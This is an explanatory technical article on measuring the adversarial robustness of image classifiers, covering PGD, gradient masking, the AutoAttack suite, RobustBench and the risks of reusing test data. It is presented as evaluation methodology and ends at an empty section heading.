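# Measuring Adversarial Robustness: AutoAttack, RobustBench, MultiRobustBench and the Misuse of Test Data

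## What robust accuracy measures and what the data splits are for

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has slightly altered to make the classifier return the wrong label. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that such alterations fail. Researchers report this as a percentage, called robust accuracy, and rank models by it on public leaderboards. Robust accuracy is harder to trust than ordinary accuracy because it depends on the strength of the attack as well as the model.

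### A frog and a budget of 8/255

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose a network correctly labels one photograph as a frog. An attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A person still sees a frog, perhaps a slightly grainy one, but an undefended network will very probably label it as something else.

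The threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the term more broadly, for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities together. Leaderboards usually fix the goal (any wrong label will do) and the knowledge (everything about the model), which leaves the set of changes. Researchers describe that set with a norm, a measure of the size of the change $\delta$, and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest size allowed. Two norms matter most:

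$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any one colour value, and the l-2 norm measures the straight-line length of the whole change. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the frog's attacker has an l-infinity budget of 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, uses that budget for CIFAR-10, along with an l-2 budget of 0.5. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Moving all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 produces an l-2 length of about 1.74, far over the l-2 limit, while an l-2 attacker can use the entire 0.5 on one colour value and shift it by 127 levels, far over the l-infinity limit of 8.

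These budgets are conventions that researchers chose so that any allowed change should leave the true label unchanged. Real attackers have no reason to stay within them. Carlini and colleagues still defend testing within these limits, arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly; RobustBench calls it standard accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly under every change in the threat model. For a classifier $f$, test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with true labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and a set of allowed changes $\Delta$:

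$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every allowed change. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

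### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every permitted picture. Each colour value of the frog has up to 17 permitted settings, which makes roughly $10^{3780}$ candidates. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general) even for single-layer networks, so cleverer exact methods do not scale either. Random sampling is a poor substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

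Evaluators run an attack, a procedure that searches for one bad change per image, and count the images for which it finds none. Anyone can confirm a bad change by feeding the altered image to the network and checking that the label is wrong. But the attack can miss bad changes that exist, and an image counts as robust whenever the attack finds none, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no bad change exists for some images. These lower bounds are often far below the figures that attacks produce, and RobustBench leaves them out.

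Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalise this point in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They write $L(\theta)$ for the true worst-case loss of a model with weights $\theta$ and $\hat L(\theta, f)$ for the loss that a particular attacker $f$ causes, and call the difference the model's obscurity to that attacker. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of loss on new data, but loss measured under attack always errs in the model's favour, and the error can be very large. In their experiments PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up a picture before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy against the kind of attack used in its original evaluation and less than 10% against a stronger one with the same budget.

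### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The usual search procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from the original image $x$ or a random point near it and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

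Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small nudge would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and every value moves by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit. (For the l-2 norm the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shortens the whole change if it is too long.)

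PGD is also the engine of the main defence. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its training images, and Mądry and colleagues write its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, replaces them with the attacked versions and updates the weights as usual.

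PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. This is decent evidence that PGD seldom misses points with much higher loss on the networks they tried, though they acknowledge that isolated ones could still exist.

Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the score changes when only the attack changes. All the rows below use the same weights and a budget of 8/255.

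| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| One large gradient step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The second row alone would make the classifier look nearly invulnerable. The lowest of the six figures is the best estimate of robust accuracy, but it is still an upper bound. Mądry and colleagues trained the network against seven-step PGD, the same attack that produced the 50.0% figure. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a network on the attack it was trained against is likely to overestimate its robustness.

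### Gradient masking and attacks built for one defence

Taking more steps helps only while the gradient points in a useful direction. Gradient masking is the property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail without making the model robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that rounding can cause it. A network computes a raw score for each class and picks the highest. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant changes no decision, but it pushes the network's confidence in its answer towards 100%, and the gradient of the usual loss shrinks until the computer stores it as exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack gave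 a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

Other cases come from the design of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partially. One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones and four zeros. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no usable gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 80% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues ran the true encoding forwards and substituted a smooth ramp only when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training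 alone.

The original evaluation of that defence contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made on a different network had already cut its accuracy to 67%, which should not happen if 80% is the worst case. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker has to work from queries or a substitute network (as in the second and third rows of the table). Since a white-box attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge, a black-box attack that does better is a sign that the white-box attack has got stuck. Athalye and colleagues list similar symptoms, such as a single gradient step beating many small ones, or an attack failing on some images even with no limit on the size of its changes.

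An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works, like the attack on the smooth ramp above. An attacker with white-box access has all the weights but can still run an off-the-shelf attack with its default settings, which isn't adaptive. Even an attack meant to be adaptive can fail to break a weak defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which their own developers had evaluated with adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. That now looks a little too strong, because *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches for attacks suited to a given defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool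 found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the fixed suite of four attacks that RobustBench uses as its standard test, so a fixed suite can miss many adversarial examples.

### Training, validation and test images

CIFAR-10 comes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, but machine learning also needs a validation set. Researchers use the training images to set the model's weights. They use validation images to make the choices that training leaves open, such as which checkpoint (the weights saved at one point in training) to keep, which step size to use or which of two methods to publish. They use the test images to compute the final score, which is a fair estimate of performance on new images only if no earlier decision depended on the test images.

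The dataset has no validation split, so anyone who wants one has to take it out of the training images and train on fewer. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) object that choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score "leaks test set information". In one experiment, they set aside 1,000 training images to choose the checkpoint instead. Using the test set is tempting because it is already available and labeled. The temptation is stronger in adversarial training than elsewhere, because robust accuracy on new images can fall late in training.

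Reusing an attack requires the same care as reusing test images. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluation on test data, because developers who change the defence after seeing the result need a new attack designed for the changed version.

### How much of a difference is noise

Even a perfect attack on an untouched test set gives an uncertain number, because the test images are a sample. Each image either survives or does not, so if a share $p$ of all such images would survive, the standard error of the measured share on $n$ images is

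$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and the full 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. With 1,000 images, a common choice because strong attacks are slow, it is 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for a robust accuracy of 50% it runs from roughly 49% to 51% on the full set and from 47% to 53% on the smaller one.

Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise when both are tested on the same images, since they tend to fail on the same hard ones. If exactly one of the two models classifies the image correctly under attack in 10% of cases and their scores are close, the standard error of the difference on 10,000 images is about 0.3 points. Selecting the best of several models on the test set inflates its score. If ten equally good models had independent errors of 0.5 points each, the best would score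 about 0.8 points above its true level on average, by chance. The effect is smaller for real candidates because they find the same images hard, but it always favours the model selected on the test set.

Testing on more images reduces sampling error, but a weak attack still overstates robustness however many images are used. Judging a published robust accuracy therefore requires checking separately whether the attack was strong enough to find the changes that break the model and whether the test data stayed unused until the final evaluation.

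## AutoAttack: four attacks run as one test

AutoAttack is a program that tests a classifier by running four attacks in sequence, with settings fixed in advance. Croce and Hein built it in 2020 because published robustness figures depended heavily on how well each research team had tuned its own attack. They blamed many of the bad evaluations on two parts of projected gradient descent (PGD), its constant step size and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish. AutoAttack includes two corrected versions of PGD, along with FAB and Square Attack, which work on different principles and sometimes break a model when PGD can't.

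### Auto-PGD chooses its own step size

Ordinary PGD requires a choice of step size, and the best choice differs from model to model. Large steps cross the permitted set quickly but overshoot its best points, while small steps increase the loss reliably but may never get far from the starting point. Extra iterations don't solve this. When Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations at seven different step sizes on adversarially trained networks, the loss soon stopped rising for all except extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results. Reporting "PGD with 1,000 steps" therefore gives readers little information about how strong the attack was.

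Auto-PGD, their replacement, begins with a step of $2\varepsilon$. For the frog with its budget of 8/255, one such step can carry a colour value all the way from its lower limit to its upper limit, a move of 16 levels. Each iteration takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $z$ and then blends that step with the previous movement:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta^k s^k\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

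Here $\eta^k$ is the current step size and $s^k$ is the direction that ordinary PGD would take. The second line adds momentum by summing three quarters of the new step and one quarter of the last movement. This steadies the path while the steps are still large.

At certain iterations the attack reviews its progress and decides whether to halve the step. Croce and Hein call these iterations checkpoints, but they have nothing to do with saved weights, so "reviews" is a safer word here. As fractions $r_j$ of the whole run, the reviews fall at $r_0 = 0$, $r_1 = 0.22$ and then

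$$r_{j+1} = r_j + \max\{r_j - r_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06\}$$

Each gap between reviews is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. In a run of 100 iterations, the gaps are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the reviews at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

The attack halves the step at a review if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss. At iteration 22, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have raised it for the step size to survive.
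- The step size did not change at the last review, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The condition on the best loss detects paths that cycle. The loss might rise slightly on three steps, fall back to its starting value on the fourth and repeat, which would pass the 75% test with no overall increase.

When the attack halves the step, it also returns to the best point it has found. A smaller step makes the search more local, so the search should start from the most promising place. If the attack halves the step at each of the first seven reviews, the step falls from 16 levels to an eighth of a level by iteration 93.

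The user chooses only the number of iterations, and the schedule scales with it. With 1,000 iterations, the first review comes at iteration 220, so the attack explores with large steps for longer than in a short run. Its loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Researchers call a network's raw class scores logits. The network converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the picture is

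$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $y$ is the true class. When $p_y$ is nearly 1 and the other probabilities are nearly 0, every term disappears. Croce and Hein replaced this loss with the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_{\mathrm{rival}}}{h_1 - h_3}$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{rival}}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$ are all the logits sorted from highest to lowest. The numerator is the true class's lead over its closest rival. The value lies between −1 and 0 when the network is right and is positive when it is wrong.

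Four invented logits show what the division achieves.

| | Frog (true class) | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.862 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Logit × 100 | 500 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Probability, as the computer stores it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original logits, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. With the multiplied logits it is −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.5. Multiplying the logits leaves the loss unchanged for every picture, so its gradient is unchanged too. The cross-entropy gradient, however, becomes zero. The cat's probability falls from 0.117 to about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can hold, so the computer stores it as zero and every term in the gradient is zero too.

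The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the denominator equal to the numerator for every correctly classified image, and the loss for those images would always be −1.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label $t$, and running it once for each plausible label often works better than simply pushing away from the true one:

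$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4)}$$

The denominator changes because the target may be the third-highest class. If the target is "dog" in the example above, the old denominator would give −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1, a constant, so the attack would again have no gradient to follow. The new one gives −4/4.5, or about −0.89. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change this value either.

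Croce and Hein tested the step-size rule and the new DLR loss separately on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum), all with the same budget. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, and its average robust accuracy was 54.00%, against 54.84% for the strongest single version of PGD. Switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR cut the average to 48.53%. The loss therefore mattered more than the step size, though a few models with badly masked gradients account for most of that drop. On the most robust networks, the two losses usually gave results within about two points of each other.

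The targeted version of Auto-PGD also found more adversarial examples than the untargeted one for 35 of 36 models across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For one model, it lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the untargeted version was usually slightly better.

### FAB looks for the smallest change

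PGD searches for any change within the budget that alters the predicted label, while FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary attack) searches for the smallest such change and then checks whether it fits the budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed FAB to follow the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer switches between classes.

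That surface is curved, but close to any one picture the network behaves roughly like a linear function, and the distance to a flat boundary has a simple formula. For the l-infinity norm, the estimated distance from a picture $x$ of class $c$ to the boundary with class $l$ is

$$d = \frac{|z_l(x) - z_c(x)|}{\|\nabla z_l(x) - \nabla z_c(x)\|_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the gradient difference. Suppose "frog" leads "cat" by 2 and that sum is 100. Moving every colour value by 0.02 in the helpful direction would close the gap, so the boundary is about 0.02 away, or five levels, which is within the budget of eight. Multiplying all the logits by 100 turns the fraction into 200/10,000, which is still 0.02. FAB therefore gives the same result however a network scales its scores, and it has no step size to tune.

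In each iteration, FAB projects both the current picture and the original onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two results, overshooting slightly. Including the original keeps the change from growing unnecessarily large. When the label flips, FAB records the altered picture if it is the closest so far, shrinks the change by 10% and continues from there. At the end, it uses three more evaluations to trim the best change along the straight line back to the original. Because the output is a distance, one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget, while PGD needs a new run for each.

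The basic version of FAB needs the gradient of every logit at each iteration. This is practical with ten classes but takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000. AutoAttack instead uses a targeted version that works with the boundary between the correct class and one chosen class at a time.

### Square Attack uses no gradients at all

FAB and both versions of Auto-PGD depend on gradients, so a network with useless gradients can defeat all of them. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that needs only the scores the network returns. It uses random search, which tries random changes to the image, keeps each one that helps, and builds on it.

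For the l-infinity norm, the attack begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe up or down by the full $\varepsilon$ at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, especially sensitive to this pattern. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, set the change everywhere in the square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
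3. Run the network and compute the lead of the true class over its closest rival.
4. Keep the new square if the lead has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.

Every trial picture changes almost every colour value by the full budget (values near pure black or white have less room), because successful l-infinity attacks tend to end up with changes that large anyway. An l-2 attacker has one budget for the entire picture, so the l-2 version removes the change from one square window and uses the freed budget to strengthen the change in another.

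The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover about 80% of the image, which means a side of 29 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image. This share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries, which brings the side down to 4 pixels. Croce and Hein took this schedule from a 10,000-query version and did not compress it when they cut the number of queries to 5,000, so AutoAttack never reaches the smallest squares.

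### Ten images and the worst-case rule

The public code and documentation for *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) list the settings of the standard version. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs once, without restarts. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss and targeted FAB each run against nine target classes. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, while on ImageNet they are the nine wrong classes that the network scores highest on the unmodified image. Every run of these three gradient-based attacks has 100 iterations. Square Attack is allowed 5,000 queries.

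An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The combined score can therefore be much lower than the score under any single attack, as in an example with ten invented images. The network misclassifies image 10 before any attack.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy under this attack alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 5 | 60% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
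| FAB, targeted | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Square Attack | 1, 6 | 70% |
| All four together | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 30% |

Five images withstand the strongest attack, but only images 7, 8 and 9 withstand all four. Square Attack is the weakest, but it still lowers the final score because it breaks an image that the others miss. FAB breaks more images than Square Attack but doesn't lower the score, because other attacks also break each of those images.

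AutoAttack normally drops an image as soon as one attack succeeds and passes only the remaining images to the next attack. This saves time and gives the same combined score, apart from random variation, but the accuracy it prints after each attack reflects all the attacks run so far. If accuracy falls from 51% to 50% when Square Attack runs last, Square Attack may still be strong, because earlier attacks may have already removed images it would also have fooled. To compare the attacks with one another, a user has to run each on the full set, which the software offers as an option.

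The cost of an image depends on how long it survives. Counting each forward pass (computing the scores) and each backward pass (computing a gradient) as one, an image that withstands everything needs roughly this many:

| Attack | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 × 2 | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × (100 × 3 + 3) | 2,727 |
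| Square Attack | 5,000 × 1 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 9,727 |

Robust models are therefore the slowest to test. *Less is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 6,683 passes per image on a CIFAR-10 network with 67.8% robust accuracy. The surviving images would account for about 6,600 of those. The run took 41 minutes for 1,000 images on one graphics processor, so the full test set would take nearly seven hours. By the same calculation, a large vision transformer (a newer and heavier design) would take almost 17 hours. Those times are for a single threat model. MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard that covers many threat models, uses a reduced set of attacks.

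A more expensive version called AutoAttack+ adds untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and untargeted FAB, and gives each untargeted gradient-based attack five restarts.

### What happened to 49 published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, which always return the same answer for the same image. Of these, 43 were trained for l-infinity robustness and six for l-2. Most came from papers at recent leading conferences, and Croce and Hein used the original weights where possible. They tested on the full test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

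AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but that model's developers had used PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation. Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test images, so sampling error may partly explain differences of a point or two, but it cannot explain a fall of 30 points.

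The corrections also changed the ranking of the models, so researchers who trusted the published figures would have spent their time improving the wrong methods. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published robust accuracy fell from 68.7% and 66.9% to 36.45% and 26.93% under AutoAttack. A plain adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, which put it well ahead of both.

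For one MNIST model, AutoAttack's result can be checked against a proof. The model's developers trained it so that they could prove part of its robustness, and the proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, compared with the published 96.38%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Most of the other models have no such proof, so their AutoAttack scores are only upper bounds.

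Croce and Hein's documentation has a longer list, which runs to the end of 2020. By then, many published figures match AutoAttack's almost exactly. The top CIFAR-10 entry, for example, has 65.87% in its paper and 65.88% in the list. Presumably developers had started to run AutoAttack themselves, or something about as strong. But one 2020 entry dropped from a published 71.22% to 1.35% under AutoAttack.

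### Why a strong attack needs weaker company

Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was the best all-round attack in the suite. On its own, it gave lower robust accuracy than the published evaluation for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for targeted FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack.

Five CIFAR-10 networks from the study suggest an answer. Pang and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual cross-entropy training loss, and Pang and colleagues (2019) combined several different networks. Chan and colleagues (2020) regularized the network's gradients. Xiao and colleagues (2020) made the network discontinuous by setting all but the strongest activations in each layer to zero. Carmon and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training with extra unlabelled images. The budget is 8/255, except for Pang and colleagues' 2019 network (0.02) and Xiao and colleagues' network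 (0.031).

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, 2020 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Pang, 2019 | 93.44% | 0.18% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 88.55% | 0.00% |
| Chan, 2020 | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao, 2020 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
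| Carmon, 2019 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |

The 2020 network of Pang and colleagues still classifies 89.48% of the images correctly under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which would have been an extraordinary result that year. When the same search uses the targeted DLR loss instead, the network misclassifies every image. The original paper reported 31.4% robust accuracy, so Pang and colleagues had found many of the failures but far from all of them.

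Each of the other attacks also does badly on at least one model. Croce and Hein measured each attack's largest gap to the best single attack on the same model. The gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted loss. They give 70 for Square Attack, but their own appendix shows a gap of 88.5 on the 2019 network of Pang and colleagues.

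The network of Xiao and colleagues accounts for two of these worst cases. Its scores jump as the image changes, so gradients do not reliably point to the decision boundary, and FAB finds no adversarial examples. Square Attack does best because it does not use gradients. When Croce and Hein ran it with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 images, robust accuracy fell to 8.0%, so the standard AutoAttack figure of 18.50% was about ten points too high. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Since 2021, its software has included automatic checks that flag models for which the standard version may not be enough.

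The full AutoAttack suite finds one more adversarial example in 10,000 images than Auto-PGD with the targeted loss alone when attacking Carmon and colleagues' network, whose gradients work properly.

### Models that answer at random

Some defences add randomness, such as noise in the picture or inside the network, so the same picture can receive different labels on different runs. This makes attacks harder because a gradient from one run reflects that run's noise, and a change that fools the network once may fail the next time.

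AutoAttack's version for randomised models handles the noisy gradient by computing it 20 times at each point and following the average, a technique called expectation over transformation. According to Croce and Hein's documentation, this version runs only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. At 20 gradients per iteration, each attack needs about 4,000 passes per image. The 2020 paper also ran a modified Square Attack, which accepted a square if it reduced the average lead over 20 passes. It generally left out FAB because FAB stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a little noise can push the image back to its correct label.

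The 2020 study includes nine tests of randomised CIFAR-10 models. Croce and Hein ran each model five times on the finished adversarial examples and averaged the results. All nine scores were lower than the published ones, seven by more than 10 points, including three by more than 25. One model, tested on 1,000 images because it was slow, fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. Another fell from 47.6% to 9.92%, although Croce and Hein estimated the 47.6% by extrapolating from other figures in the original paper.

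Here cross-entropy was the better loss in every test, the reverse of the result for the deterministic models. The DLR loss has little further effect once the label is wrong, whereas cross-entropy keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class, which makes the label more likely to stay wrong when the noise is drawn again.

Changes that work only once have been harder to deal with. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the code, point out that AutoAttack decides whether an example is adversarial from a single evaluation. If an altered picture fools the network in one run out of three and AutoAttack checks it on that run, it marks the image as broken and later attacks skip it, even though the network would label the altered picture correctly most of the time. Liu and colleagues changed how the program selects examples to account for this. They were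 studying diffusion-based purification, a defence that cleans a picture with an image generator before classifying it and uses randomness at every step. A plain AutoAttack score for such a defence deserves little confidence unless the evaluators say how they handled repeated runs.

### Shorter runs and smaller samples

AutoAttack's documentation still gives the standard settings of August 2020, and as of September 2025 nobody had changed the code since May 2024. Recent papers that use the standard version therefore run essentially the same test as five years ago, but they differ in how many images they use and whether they run all four attacks.

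Melis and colleagues measured how much each attack contributes by adding the attacks one at a time against three robust networks from RobustBench, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. On the network with 67.8% robust accuracy, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 28.6% of the images misclassified, including those the network already got wrong. Adding the targeted version raised that to 32.2%. Adding FAB and Square Attack broke no more images but raised the average number of passes from 1,440 to 6,683. On the other two networks, these two attacks broke at most one or two more images. Random starting points and averaged gradients also made almost no difference, as one would expect for models that contain no randomness.

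The results were very different for a network that uses the discontinuous defence of Xiao and colleagues. After the two Auto-PGD attacks, the network still classified 24.4% of the images correctly. FAB did not change that figure, but Square Attack lowered it to 13.5%.

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on ordinary robust models and keeping the full suite for when the evaluator suspects masked gradients. This is sensible for quick feedback during development but risky for a final score, because developers often don't suspect masked gradients until a different kind of attack succeeds. The three networks on which FAB and Square Attack seemed useless came from a leaderboard that had already tested them with AutoAttack, so they are a poor guide to an untested defence. Avoiding an error of ten points is worth five extra hours of computing.

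The small sample also limits these findings. The 95% interval for the 67.8% network is about ±2.9 points on 1,000 images, compared with ±0.9 on the full 10,000. The other two networks scored 58.6% and 58.1%, a difference of five images, which is too small to rank them. Comparing attacks on the same images is more precise, but a count of zero doesn't rule out a small effect. If FAB and Square Attack broke an extra 0.3% of all images, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. The full-test-set results from 2020 include effects of about that size. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 56.03% under the complete suite and 56.27% under Auto-PGD with the targeted loss alone.

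## RobustBench: entry rules, scores and entries later revised

AutoAttack scores are comparable only if everyone runs the suite on the same images with the same budget. Croce and Hein's list of results grew into RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models and publish a lower figure whenever somebody finds a stronger attack. Most of these corrections on the main CIFAR-10 list lower the score by a few images in ten thousand. Four are much larger, and three of those showed that a model that had appeared to improve on an existing network was actually less robust.

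### Datasets and budgets

Croce and colleagues set up leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The l-infinity budget is 8/255 on both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an l-2 leaderboard with a budget of 0.5. The maintainers test CIFAR models on all 10,000 test images and ImageNet models on a fixed set of 5,000. ImageNet models differ in input resolution, so each developer has to state how to resize and crop the images.

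Footnotes on the CIFAR-10 list mark seven entries that use a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255, which makes the attacker's task slightly harder.

Separate lists cover common corruptions such as fog, blur and digital noise, which involve no attacker. The score is the average accuracy over types and strengths of corruption, not the worst case. According to the project's documentation, Croce and colleagues discovered in May 2022 that their code for this test was resizing and cropping ImageNet pictures that already had the right size. Fixing the error swapped the top two entries.

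### Models that the leaderboard does not accept

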